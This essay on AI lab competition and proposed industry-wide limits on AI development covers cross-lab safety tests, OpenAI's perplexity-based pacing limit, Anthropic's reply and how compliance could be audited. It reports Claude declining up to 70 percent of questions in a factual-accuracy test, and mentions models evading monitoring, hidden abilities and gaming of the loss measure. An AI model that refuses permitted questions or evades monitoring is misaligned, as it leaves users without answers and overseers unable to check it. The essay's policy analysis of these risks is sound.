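Companies also compete for a reputation for safety. According to TIME's *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic was the first laboratory to commit to safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it. OpenAI adopted a similar policy three months later, and DeepMind did so five months after that. Anthropic was also the first to announce that it had given Britain's institute early access to a model, a version of Claude 3.5.

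Rivals can also be good critics of each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults, an incentive that internal testers may lack.

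Companies can also copy weaker rules from each other. Anthropic published its clause about less careful rivals six months before OpenAI published a similar one, though nobody has shown that OpenAI copied it.

### OpenAI proposes common limits

By mid-2026, many laboratory employees thought that each company's own promises weren't enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12.

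The companies still needed a way to measure the pace. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

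The gain in score between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics seems small. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

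Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. But as Constantin points out, they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

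Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, knowing more about competitors' positions usually makes the outcome worse. However, the model leaves out agreements between companies, and companies can hardly agree on a limit without a way to tell who is near it.

### Kaplan's answer and Google's silence on the measure

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit.

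The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

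A company could also easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could use the time to find better training methods.

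Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI can accept much of this, since Pachocki already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure and asked for "other measurements". The companies' remaining differences also fit their interests. A limit on pretraining loss alone would leave OpenAI free to improve its reasoning models, while broader measures would show how much of Anthropic's research is automated.

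VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on December 2 that Google DeepMind had called for strict limits on the same day as OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis's July plan for a testing body also allowed for a coordinated slowdown. But Google doesn't seem to have published a loss curve for Gemini or taken a position on perplexity as the measure. If Google didn't take part, OpenAI and Anthropic would be limiting themselves while the company with the most chips remained free to continue.

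### What would make a limit checkable

The companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the test. Davidmanheim also notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and the second model's lower score makes it look far more advanced. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and an outside body could keep the test text secret.

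Cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and a single such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that, but might miss subtler tricks. They therefore want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and perhaps train a model further to reveal abilities its developer has hidden. The auditors would need access to unreleased models, because a company could cross the limit months before launching a model.

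Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk staff.

Competition can make it harder to check whether companies are keeping their safety promises. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers still have to trust its judgement. Rival companies would have to do the same if such reports were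 the only evidence that Anthropic was keeping to a limit. A joint inspectorate that saw all three companies' evidence and published only its verdicts would reduce this problem, provided the companies trusted it with their secrets.

Someone also has to act on what the inspectors find. A company gains by secretly breaking the agreement if

g > q × P

where g is the value of getting ahead, q is the chance of being caught and P is the penalty. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet supply a q or a P. Governments could provide both, and their approval might also be necessary, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit among the principles for legislation that Amodei has proposed.

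Larsen and colleagues support OpenAI's idea although it is incomplete, because companies could improve a first standard later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause without using them. A company that broke the agreement could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the pause. In the inequality, g grows for as long as the limit holds, so inspections strict enough in the first month may be too weak a year later.
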